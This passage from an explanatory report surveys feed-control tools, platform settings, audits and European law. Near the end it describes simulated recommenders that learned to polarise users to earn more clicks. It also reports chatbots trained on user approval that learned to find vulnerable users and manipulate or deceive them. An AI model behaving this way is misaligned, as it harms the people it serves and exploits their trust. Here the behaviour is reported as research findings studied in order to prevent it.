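Other researchers have given users different controls. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers a much longer list of values for re-ranking X. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary words. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed whose settings panel shows each stage of the ranking. Bonsai and MySky run on Bluesky, a social network whose open technology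 lets outsiders build feeds.

| System | What users set | Posts it can rank | User studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz sliders | Weights for 19 values | Roughly 200 to 270 that X has already picked | 141 and 250 people, one session each |
| Alexandria | Weights for 78 values | About 70 at a time that X has already picked | 12 interviews; 257 people for ten minutes |
| Bonsai | A description, then sources, topics and priorities | Recent posts from chosen sources on Bluesky | 15 people for a median of 11 days |
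| MySky | Shares for four sources; weights for engagement and constructiveness | Posts from across Bluesky | None reported |

Alexandria combines six lists of values. Three come from psychology, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and three concern online platforms, including the list that Stray and colleagues drew up for recommenders. Kolluri and colleagues began with 145 entries, dropped those that no single post can express, such as "diversity of content", and merged those that usually occurred together. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each post 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has chosen. The same weighted sum then combines these scores.

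Ten of the twelve people interviewed preferred the full library to the single list they had tried first. Since everyone saw the shorter list first, some may just have enjoyed getting more options. In the larger study, the 44 people who had the full library set about half of its values in one short session. They tended to raise "cheerful", "usefulness" and "wisdom", and to lower "restraint" and "spam, reposts, bots". Several of these are qualities of a post rather than aims in life, so Alexandria records what people like to read as well as what they value. Some participants who had only one of the lists asked for values related to material wealth. The full library of 78 values has none, though Schwartz's nineteen include one.

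Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that Alexandria, unlike Schwartz's circle, doesn't record which values conflict. But their formula doesn't use the circle either. The nineteen sliders move independently, so a user can set both tradition and novelty to 1 without being warned that the two may conflict. The researchers acknowledge that this hid some conflicts. They also report that users tended to treat neighbouring values alike, but the correlation is weak (0.15 in magnitude), and under their formula for distance, it would mean the opposite.

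Bonsai builds a feed from a sentence or two written by the user, such as a request for research on bees and no politics. GPT-4o suggests accounts, existing feeds and search terms, and turns the request into a list of things to include or limit, which the user can edit. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits, and the system removes any post that gets 0. It orders the rest by fit, recency and popularity, and the user chooses how much each counts.

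Words can express conditions that a set of weights cannot. One participant wanted to see what certain researchers posted about their work but not what they posted about politics, and was pleased with the result. Participants also liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that they would then see more like it. That would break the loop that may have filled X's feeds with posts people object to. But Bonsai's measure of popularity counts a reply as two likes, so a user who gives popularity a high weight will again see more of the posts that other people argue about.

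Annotators judged that 70% of a sample of posts from the feeds fitted the user's instructions and that 7%, or about one in fourteen, should have been excluded. That many unwanted posts would annoy someone tired of politics, but would make the feed nearly useless to someone with a phobia.

The feeds also took work. Four of the fifteen participants kept refining theirs and thought it worth the effort, and five settled for roughly what they got at first. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. All but one were academics, and all were already active on Bluesky, so the general public would probably have less patience. One participant wanted more control but also wanted to stay lazy, and suggested that users state some preferences and the system learn others from their behaviour.

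MySky requires less of its users, who divide the feed among people they follow, posts those people liked, authors and topics they have liked before, and popular posts. The shares add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others, and users can see a trade-off that is hidden when they set nineteen independent sliders. They also choose how much weight to give predicted engagement and how much to give constructiveness. An angry post can count as constructive, but according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower a post's constructiveness score, while reasoning, personal experience, curiosity and respect raise it.

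So MySky's designers define the constructiveness that users can turn up or down. DiResta and her collaborator Jonathan Stray are open about this, and argue that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place". They also stress how powerful default settings are. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, the default gives engagement and constructiveness equal weight. In *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026), the project reports more than 60,000 daily users, but that number doesn't measure how many of them have ever moved a slider. The evidence MySky's developers cite for constructive ranking comes from an earlier experiment on other platforms.

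### Posts that never reach the sliders

The Schwartz sliders and Alexandria can only rearrange posts that X has already selected, largely for predicted engagement. If none of the 210 posts in the pool expresses humility, no weight can add it to the feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reply that participants could still recognise their feeds, and that a platform could apply users' values earlier, when it chooses candidates from everything people have posted.

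They also found the filter convenient, because every post had already passed it and they saw no need to include engagement in their own formula. That is reasonable for a browser extension, but it means the experiments can't show what a feed selected by values from the start would be like. Such a feed might contain many more posts about caring, and it might also be dull. Bonsai and MySky avoid X's filter because they can gather posts themselves, although Bluesky has fewer posts to gather. Bonsai's method would be hard to run on a large platform, since it sends every candidate post through a large language model.

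### Feeds that show only agreeable values

A more serious objection is that people will use such controls to hide whatever they disagree with. Kolluri and colleagues call the result a "values-based filter bubble". Values correlate with political views, so a user who raises tradition and lowers tolerance might get mostly conservative posts without asking for political content. Some of Bonsai's users felt uneasy about this. One said they were always creating an echo chamber anyway, but that writing down the rules felt bad. Another wanted to see less of a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to put this into words when the people living through it couldn't tune it out.

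The studies offer little evidence on whether these feeds narrow what people see. In the second slider experiment, all four groups of values became stronger in the feeds on average, because posts that express any value tended to replace posts that express none. This is evidence against a general narrowing, but a few people could still have shut out half the circle of values. Several Bonsai users said they had found newspapers and authors they would never otherwise have seen. None of the studies counted how many opposing views people saw before and after they used the feeds.

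Kolluri and colleagues answer that engagement-ranked feeds already create bubbles and give users no way out. This answer is convincing when the alternative is X's default feed, but less so when it is a feed designed for variety. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how much users can adjust their feeds. An algorithm might let people change how often they see a value only within the range that most other users see, so that nobody could completely mute posts expressing tolerance. It might also look for posts that express opposing values but are appreciated by people on both sides. Both ideas seem workable, but someone would have to decide how much disagreeable material each person must see.

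The formula works equally well whoever sets the weights. A government could set conformity to rules to 1 for an entire country, and a company could quietly lower the weight on preserving nature to please an oil firm that advertises with it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues name the risk that platforms or governments will force values on people and promise to discuss safeguards, but they don't return to it in their discussion section. Their general argument for letting users set the weights partly addresses the risk, since a user who can see and change a weight can undo what someone else has set. But users lose that protection if the law or the company removes the sliders.

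Publishing the code, as MySky does, lets outsiders check how the ranking works. That makes secret changes harder but wouldn't stop a government from changing the ranking openly. Alexandria has a similar problem before any ranking happens, because somebody must decide which values enter the library and how to define them. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether a committee should do this or anyone should be able to add a value within set rules. El Malki and colleagues worry about "user agency theatre", in which a company could add controls that hardly anyone uses, point to them when critics complain, and leave the default feed as it was.

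### Whether such a feed changes its user

None of these studies measured whether people's values changed with use. Participants in the slider experiments filled in the values questionnaire once, before a single session. El Malki and colleagues interviewed Bonsai's users at the beginning and the end, but asked about their feeds, not their priorities in life.

There is some reason to expect an effect, because many of the people interviewed about Alexandria had no particular values in mind until they saw the list. One came across "obedient", thought of videos that celebrate traditional wives, and realised that they didn't want to see them. The list may only have given this person a word for an existing dislike, but choosing from it may help other people form the preferences they then set with the sliders.

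The larger effect could come through X's own algorithm. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask what would happen if users engaged more with the posts their weights had promoted. A user who sets caring to 1 sees more posts like the nurse's and likes some of them. X's model learns from the likes and adds more such posts to the pool, and the slider then ranks those higher too. After a few months, caring posts could dominate the feed far more than they did when the user approved it, even if the user hasn't changed any settings. This might deepen the user's commitment to caring, or it might make them tired of such posts. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to such feeds at random and repeat the questionnaire over months.

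Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also recommend letting people revise their settings, since values can shift after events such as a bereavement or a move. One of their ideas is an "aligns with my values" button on posts, which would let users refine their profile as they read instead of returning to nineteen sliders. But users can only mark posts they see, and their earlier settings would have helped choose those posts.

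## Controls that platforms offer and laws require

The value sliders for X exist only as a research tool, so most people depend on the controls in the app itself. The largest platforms added several in 2026. Instagram and Facebook users can now type what they want to see more or less of. Platforms usually treat such a request as one signal among many, so later behaviour can outweigh it. European and British laws require some controls but have few rules about how long a user's choice must last.

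### What users can set

Instagram launched Your Algorithm in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos, and had extended it to the rest of the app by June 2026. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), users see a summary of their inferred interests and can type in topics they want more or less of. A recommended post may carry a label such as "From Running", which identifies the interest behind the recommendation. Users can therefore find and correct wrongly inferred interests.

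Facebook followed in October 2026. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, reports that users can describe what they want in ordinary words, that Facebook may ask follow-up questions, and that recommendations change within the same session. If someone asks for fewer sad dog videos, a follow-up question could find out whether they still want to see appeals from animal shelters, as some people would.

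The table compares these controls with others on Meta's apps and TikTok.

| Control | What the user enters | What the platform does with it | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Topics to see more or less of | Updates one list of interests for the whole app | Bring more posts from followed accounts |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Topics, or a request in ordinary words | Combines it with behaviour | Replace the evidence from behaviour |
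| Dear Algo (Threads) | A public post that begins "Dear Algo" | Adjusts the feed for three days | Keep the request private |
| Manage Topics (TikTok) | How often broad subjects should appear | Recommends them more or less often | Remove a subject entirely |
| Hidden Words (Instagram) | Words, hashtags or emojis | Hides suggested posts that contain them | Catch an image without a caption |
| Sensitive content control (Instagram) | One level for all sensitive content | Limits recommendations to that level | Treat gore and nudity differently |

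Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, pointed out that when Instagram's control reached the main feed, it didn't let people ask for more from the accounts they follow. They have to switch to a separate chronological feed for that.

Hidden Words comes closest to a setting for personal convictions. Meta's *User Control* gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "meat", "steak" or a drumstick emoji in the caption. TikTok also has keyword filters. Like muted words on X, Hidden Words misses images whose captions don't contain the listed words. The sensitive content control is less precise, since someone who objects to nudity on religious grounds but wants to see war footage has to limit both or neither.

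Dear Algo suits temporary wishes. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the examples of wanting more posts during a basketball game, or fewer about a television series one hasn't caught up on. Other people can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds. Dear Algo is very poorly suited to sensitivities. A woman who wanted to avoid baby photographs after a miscarriage would have to say so publicly and repeat the request every three days. Threads has since added another control, Your Algo, which Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* dates to June 2026.

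Most of these settings concern topics rather than values such as caring. Facebook's may be an exception, because a user could ask it for fewer posts that mock poor people, and a language model might recognise such posts whatever their subject. In its announcement, as Sunil quotes it, Meta promises that the model will take account of the "intent" behind a request, but gives no test results.

### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

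Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks, this person reads everything about the disease and watches videos about treatments. The test results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. The person might tell the feed to stop, then watch another video about the disease a month later. Trattner asks whether the instruction or the later behaviour should count for more.

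If a feed treats a user's request to see less of a topic as only one signal in its ranking, the topic can return even though the user never cancelled the request. In an invented example, the feed gives videos about a disease a score of 0.60 for predicted interest, then subtracts 0.25 because the user asked for fewer of them. At 0.35, they rank below the local news, which scores 0.40. Then a celebrity falls ill with the disease, the user watches two videos about it, and the predicted interest rises to 0.70. The feed still subtracts 0.25, but the videos now score 0.45 and return to the top. If the feed had instead removed the topic before scoring, watching those videos would not have brought it back.

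Platforms also have far more data on behaviour than on requests. In 2022, Facebook introduced two buttons, Show more and Show less, which it has since renamed Interested and Not interested. Meta (2022) explained that its engineers had to train a model to generalise from the relatively few examples these buttons supplied. They also noticed that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. According to Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*, pressing Show more raised a post's ranking score only temporarily. Similarly, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that a topic the user adds to Your Algorithm on Facebook gets extra weight for a limited period.

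Trattner proposes three rules. An explicit pause or removal should last for the stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. Users should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, which a full reset of the feed doesn't allow. And the platform should explain what will replace the paused or removed content. A softer "show less" request can remain open to revision, as long as users know this when they choose it.

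There is a case for letting users' behaviour override their settings. The woman who blocked baby photographs after her miscarriage may be pregnant two years later and have forgotten the setting, and her searches for prams would then be a better guide to what she wants. Trattner's rules partly allow for this, because a block on recommendations would not affect search and could have an end date. A platform could also ask her whether to lift the block, although the question might come at a painful time.

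A platform should probably still follow a user's instruction about a sensitivity, even when their later viewing seems to contradict it. That viewing is poor evidence of a change of mind, because frightening content also holds attention. Wrongly lifting a block is also worse than wrongly keeping one. A user who no longer needs a block misses some posts and can remove it, but a user whose block is wrongly lifted finds out by seeing what they asked not to see. The case is weaker for ordinary tastes, since few people would want a moment's irritation with cooking videos to determine what they are shown for years.

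### What audits of the controls have found

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok handles such conflicts by running automated accounts on the mobile app. Each account first searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 videos. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. The researchers copied each account's feed history to new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently from then on.

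In a preliminary experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to accounts that kept watching them. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped every cooking video and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested", about the same as for accounts with no history. The accounts that used "Not Interested" watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the rejection outweighed the viewing.

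The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs, and the difference was not significant in the other five. After 200 videos of skipping or rejecting the topic, some accounts began watching it again, while others with the same history kept skipping or rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the accounts that resumed watching then got significantly more videos on the topic than those that didn't.

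| Topic | Share of feed after the account showed interest | Share without any interest shown | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An explicit rejection therefore lasted better than skipping, but later viewing overrode it in a third of the runs. The true proportion may be higher, because the test for a relapse was strict. A topic that filled 5% of the feed for the account that kept rejecting it had to fill about 12.5% for the other account to count. Sports betting seems to have returned less often than cooking, but five runs per topic are too few to be sure.

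A relapse isn't necessarily a fault, since the accounts watched every video on the topic, as someone whose interest had returned would. The change helps a person who has started cooking again but could seriously harm a gambler who gave in once after a bad day, and the viewing record looks the same in both cases. The audit didn't cover TikTok's keyword filters or topic settings, which might work better.

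Real users may get less from these buttons than automated accounts do. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers, whose browser extension sent YouTube different kinds of negative feedback. Compared with a group whose feedback never reached YouTube, asking it not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. The two audits measured different things on different platforms, but persistence probably explains part of the gap, since Kaplan's accounts rejected every video on their topic and few people are that thorough. Many of Mozilla's survey participants described managing their recommendations by trial and error, with limited success.

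Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with teenagers. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* reports that he found nine common types of control, which were quite limited and varied widely between platforms. He also concluded that little is understood about how platforms label content or how the controls alter feeds. Moy reviewed only the features, so his comparison doesn't show what happens when teenagers use them.

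It is also unclear how many people use these controls. When Instagram brought Your Algorithm to its main feed, Social Media Today predicted that people wouldn't use it, but offered no figures. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research that found people rarely adopt such features because they are hard to use, and note that TikTok puts "Not Interested" behind a long press or inside the "Share" menu. Your Algorithm may also be hard to reach. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes prototypes that would open it with a swipe.

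### Laws on feeds and filters

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires platforms to explain, in plain language, the main criteria their recommenders use and any options users have to influence those criteria. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

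A feed without profiling protects users' privacy but doesn't filter out posts on subjects they are sensitive to. According to Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, the "Following" feed on Threads shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Someone who switches to it avoids recommendations based on what they lingered over before. But if a friend they follow posts about self-harm, that post still appears. Instagram's sensitive content control wouldn't help with a similar post on Instagram, because it covers only recommendations.

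Neither article gives users a right to have a topic removed for good. In October 2025, though, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep the feed without profiling once they had chosen it. The apps had been switching back to the personalised feed when users reopened them. Meta said it would appeal. Trattner points to European Commission guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors, which recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission consults them when it judges whether a platform protects minors as the Act requires. A consumer protection law, the Digital Fairness Act, was still in preparation in November 2026.

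Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is more specific about content. Section 15 requires the largest services to give adults features that increase their control over certain legal material. This material is content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or that abuses people or incites hatred against them because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. The features must be easy to find, and services must offer registered adults the choice of whether to use them at the earliest opportunity. More people should use the features as a result, since they don't have to look for a setting they have never heard of. Services also don't have to guess who wants the features, because they ask every registered adult the same question.

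The duty's list leaves out most of the things people with sensitivities want to avoid, including needles, spiders and the deaths of animals. The Act also lets a service comply either by making the listed content less likely to appear or by alerting users to it. These two measures probably differ a great deal in their effects, because the experiments on trigger warnings found that warnings don't reduce distress and that most people look anyway.

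The duty also depends on a register of the services it covers, which the regulator, Ofcom, must draw up. Ofcom had planned to publish it in summer 2025, but after the Wikimedia Foundation went to court to challenge the rules for inclusion, Ofcom delayed publication by about a year.

A proposal from the United States would go further than either law. According to *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill would require platforms to take all reasonable steps to make users' feeds consistent with the preferences they have expressed. Platforms would then have to treat a request more like an order than a signal. Courts would still have to decide what is reasonable when a user's behaviour contradicts the request.

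### When a filter setting becomes sensitive data

A platform that follows such instructions has to store them, and in Europe some of them fall under Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals, among other things, a person's religious or philosophical beliefs, or that concerns their health, sex life or sexual orientation. The most relevant exception is explicit consent for a specified purpose.

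A note that someone has a history of self-harm is clearly health data, but it is less clear whether a setting such as "hide posts about self-harm" is, since many people without that history would choose it. The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9 of the GDPR broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an official body to publish much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The court held that the name fell under Article 9 because readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

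Later rulings extended the principle. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else. The court has not ruled on a content filter, but by the same reasoning, a filter for self-harm would probably count as health data, and so would a system's mistaken guess that a user needed one.

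If the principle holds, it applies broadly. The vegetarian in Meta's example may reveal a philosophical belief by hiding "steak", and a list that hides "pork", "beer" and "bikini" suggests a religion. The law could then make it harder to build settings that respect people's convictions. The difficulty is modest for a stated sensitivity, because the service can ask for explicit consent on the page where the user sets the filter. It is much greater for an inferred one, because a system that detects trauma from viewing habits has usually processed the data before anyone could agree to it. The GDPR therefore gives platforms a reason to ask users about their sensitivities instead of guessing.

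A badly designed control, such as Dear Algo, can weaken this protection. Article 9 makes an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, and British law retains that exception. Threads users in the UK who post a Dear Algo request for less content about self-harm "because of what I went through" may lose the article's protection for that statement by using the control as Meta designed it.

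### How the same record could be used against someone

Suppose a woman with a history of self-harm switches on a filter for self-harm content. The service must keep some record that makes it treat her differently from other users. The same record would let an advertiser find her when she is low, or let a feed that ranks by engagement predict that she is likely to linger over certain images. If the record leaked, an employer or a former partner could read it. More precise filtering tends to increase these risks, because the service needs to store more about her to distinguish recovery stories from graphic accounts.

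Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses the kinds of data protected by Article 9 of the GDPR, even if the user consents. Article 28 bans advertisements based on profiling to users whom the platform knows to be minors. But the Act defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote, so the bans do not cover a post by an influencer whom a diet brand pays directly. This gap seems to matter in practice. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites an earlier audit by the same researchers of commercial posts, including undisclosed ones, which found that profiling to minors' interests was five to eight times stronger in these posts than in formal advertising to adults.

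Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans cover a system's effect as well as its objective, so a company can't avoid liability simply by showing that it never meant to exploit anyone. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

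Even so, the bans would catch few feeds. They apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A feed that pushed self-harm videos at the woman because she lingered over them might meet that test, if her illness counts as a disability. A phobia of needles or a recent bereavement probably wouldn't count as a vulnerability, and a slow drift in someone's tastes would rarely be significant harm. A claimant would also need evidence of how she would have behaved with a different feed, which nobody can observe for any one person.

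A user's sensitivities can be exposed even if the service keeps no profile of them. A feed that learns from viewing time already records what she lingered over, and a capable model could probably infer her history from that record. Storing her filter setting adds a clear label, which makes the information easier to search for, sell or hand over to a court. But if the service refused to store the setting, she would lose the filter's protection and the viewing log would remain.

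Some designs reduce the risk without removing it. A service can store what a user wants hidden but not why, so that its record contains "no needles" rather than "phobia". It can offer one switch that hides several kinds of distressing content, which reveals less about each user but also hides some posts she would have wanted to see. It can also keep the setting separate from the data used for advertising and predicting engagement.

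A stricter design would keep the list on her phone. The platform would send more posts than she needs, each labelled by content, and the phone would discard those she wants to avoid. The platform would never receive the list, but it could infer much of it from which labelled posts her phone never displays. The phone could hide this by reporting that she had viewed them, but a feed that learns from viewing would then send her more posts like them.

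## Simulated recommenders that learn to change preferences

People can mute words, move sliders or set filters to match a feed to what they want at the time. But a recommender rewarded over many sessions can sometimes get more reward by changing what they want. Researchers have studied this mainly in simulations, where they can set a user's preferences and track how they change more directly than they could with a real person.

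### Why changing a user can pay

Suppose a film service earns 0.6 points a session by showing films that suit a viewer's current taste, for a total of 6.0 points over ten sessions. It could instead spend the first three sessions on films the viewer likes less but that gradually give the viewer a taste for crime series. If those three sessions earn 0.4 points each and the remaining seven earn 0.9 each, the total is 1.2 + 6.3 = 7.5. A service that maximizes only the current session's points would never choose the second plan, because it starts with 0.4 instead of 0.6. The second plan's total equals the first's after five sessions and exceeds it from the sixth.

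Engineers use reinforcement learning to train systems for long-term reward. SafeCRS used it to improve single lists of recommendations, but here the system adjusts its actions to increase its total reward over time. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gives the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which a large pellet is worth few points in itself but lets the player eat the ghosts, which are worth many. For a recommender, the action is recommending an item, and the reward is usually a click or watch time. Designers often make later rewards count for less. If each session in the film example counted for three-quarters as much as the one before, the second plan would no longer be the better one.

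A recommender can learn to change users' preferences without anyone intending it. If an engineer sets the goal of "most watch time over ten sessions", training can find a plan that changes users' tastes because that plan scores higher. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who raised it in 2019. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why some tastes are more useful to a recommender than others. There may be more content to satisfy them, and a strong taste produces more engagement than a mild one.

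Published accounts of working systems describe horizons shorter than ten sessions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender whose reward covered 4 to 10 hours. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on the reward from a single session. Such short horizons rule out the plan in the example, although a preference change that paid off within one evening would still be rewarded. The survey attributes the live recommender's measured gains, including 0.85% more watch time from one new feature, to changes in which videos it showed. Its developers did not measure whether users' preferences had changed.

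### Drift without an incentive

A recommender can change its users even if it never looks ahead. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, a user's taste and each item are lists of numbers, one for each feature, such as comedy or the Wild West. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the user's affinity for the item. After each recommendation, the taste changes as follows:

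new taste = old taste + step size × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1

For example, a viewer might have a taste of 0.8 for city comedies and 0.6 for westerns, written (0.8, 0.6). The service recommends a pure comedy, (1, 0), and the step size is 0.5. The affinity is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the first number, giving (1.2, 0.6). Dividing both numbers by the vector's length, 1.34, gives (0.89, 0.45). A second comedy moves the taste to (0.95, 0.32), and after ten comedies the interest in westerns is down to about 0.01.

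The viewer's affinity for comedies has risen from 0.8 to 0.95 in two steps, as their preferences shifted towards the recommendations. An operator who looked only at ratings would instead conclude that the recommender was getting better at predicting what the viewer likes.

If the affinity is negative, the taste moves away from the item. Under this rule, a recommender can succeed while knowing very little about the user. It can pick any item the user likes even slightly and keep showing it, because the user will come to love it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total reward lost this way stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. Across a population, everyone whose taste lies near a particular item ends up with their taste at that item, and the differences between them disappear. They call this "mode collapse".

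The rule is an assumption borrowed from theoretical work on political polarisation. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) collects several alternatives, including one in which a user's liking for an item rises when they click on it and falls when they ignore it. Boredom would have the opposite effect to Dean and Morgenstern's rule, since ten comedies in a row might make a western more attractive. The direction in which a simulated user's preferences drift therefore depends on the researcher's psychological assumptions.

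Users may also resist being changed. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates people who can click less when they notice their opinions drifting. Those who kept clicking at a fixed rate drifted furthest and were worth the most to the platform. Those who gradually stopped clicking returned to their original opinion but got the least out of the service. Those who clicked less only as needed to keep the drift within a limit generally did best by their own standards. That strategy requires people to notice a gradual change in themselves, which is probably harder in life than in the model. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the analysis to users who also influence one another.

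### Keeping a taste where it started

Because high ratings are so easy to get under their rule, Dean and Morgenstern propose aiming instead to keep the user's taste as close as possible to its starting point. Always recommending the closest available item doesn't achieve this. In a small catalogue, the pure comedy might be the closest film to (0.8, 0.6), but recommending it every time would still eliminate the user's interest in westerns.

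They solve this by choosing at random from a carefully weighted mix. Suppose the catalogue also has a western with some jokes, at (0.6, 0.8). If the service shows this film 64% of the time and the comedy 36% of the time, the average push on the viewer's taste is proportional to (0.66, 0.49). This points in the same direction as (0.8, 0.6), so on average the taste stays the same after rescaling. If the taste drifts towards comedy, the same mix tends to pull it back.

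The catalogue must contain suitable items to balance. A service that offers only comedies can't preserve an interest in westerns, however it weights them. The proof also assumes that each recommendation affects the user less than the one before, because otherwise the user's taste keeps fluctuating. The service must also know the user's original taste, which is hard to measure because every film shown to measure it also changes it. Dean and Morgenstern show that ratings of sufficiently varied items can in principle reveal the original taste, but they leave the case of noisy ratings to later work.

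Keeping viewers' tastes constant is also a questionable goal. By that standard, a service would fail if it helped a viewer who had always wanted to get into opera, or if a viewer tired of westerns for reasons unrelated to its recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that preferences may change without any recommendations and suggest adding this to the model.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

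Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes people's opinions as part of a strategy to get more engagement later. Their definition compares the system's behaviour with the behaviour the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two ever differ, the system exploits user tampering, regardless of anyone's intentions.

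To find out whether a system would learn to do this, they simulated a feed that makes thirty recommendations to each user. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The table gives the five users' initial chances of clicking.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
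| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, becoming more likely to click on right-wing posts, while the centrist user's chances of clicking stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans adapted this simplified rule from research suggesting that people can become more partisan when they see a lot of material from the other side.

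The recommender earned one point per click and used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action in each situation. It recorded only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked. It had no access to the users' opinions or to the rule that changed them.

With left-wing users, the trained system went through three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing posts, and they were now more left-wing than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user posts that user liked. The same phases appeared with four users who were not included in its training.

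An invented value for the random factor shows why this gets more clicks. If each right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1, seven of them raise it from 0.40 to the maximum of 0.75. The system can expect 0.7 clicks from those seven posts and 17.25 from the other 23, which are left-wing, or about 18 in total. If it showed only left-wing posts from the start, it could expect 12.

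Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the source that had done best. It earned similar rewards. They infer that tampering was unnecessary for a high score, and that training repeatedly produced it anyway. But about a third of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side and so polarise the user by accident, which weakens the comparison. A fairer alternative would avoid opposing posts once it had identified the user's side.

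Chatbots have also learned to treat users differently depending on how easily those users can be influenced. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly reveal this.

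A recommender rewarded according to a fixed model of the user's initial preferences would get no extra reward for changing them, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the model would go out of date. Someone who later became interested in politics on their own would still be shown little of it. A better remedy has to separate the changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

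### Predicting a recommender's effect before launch

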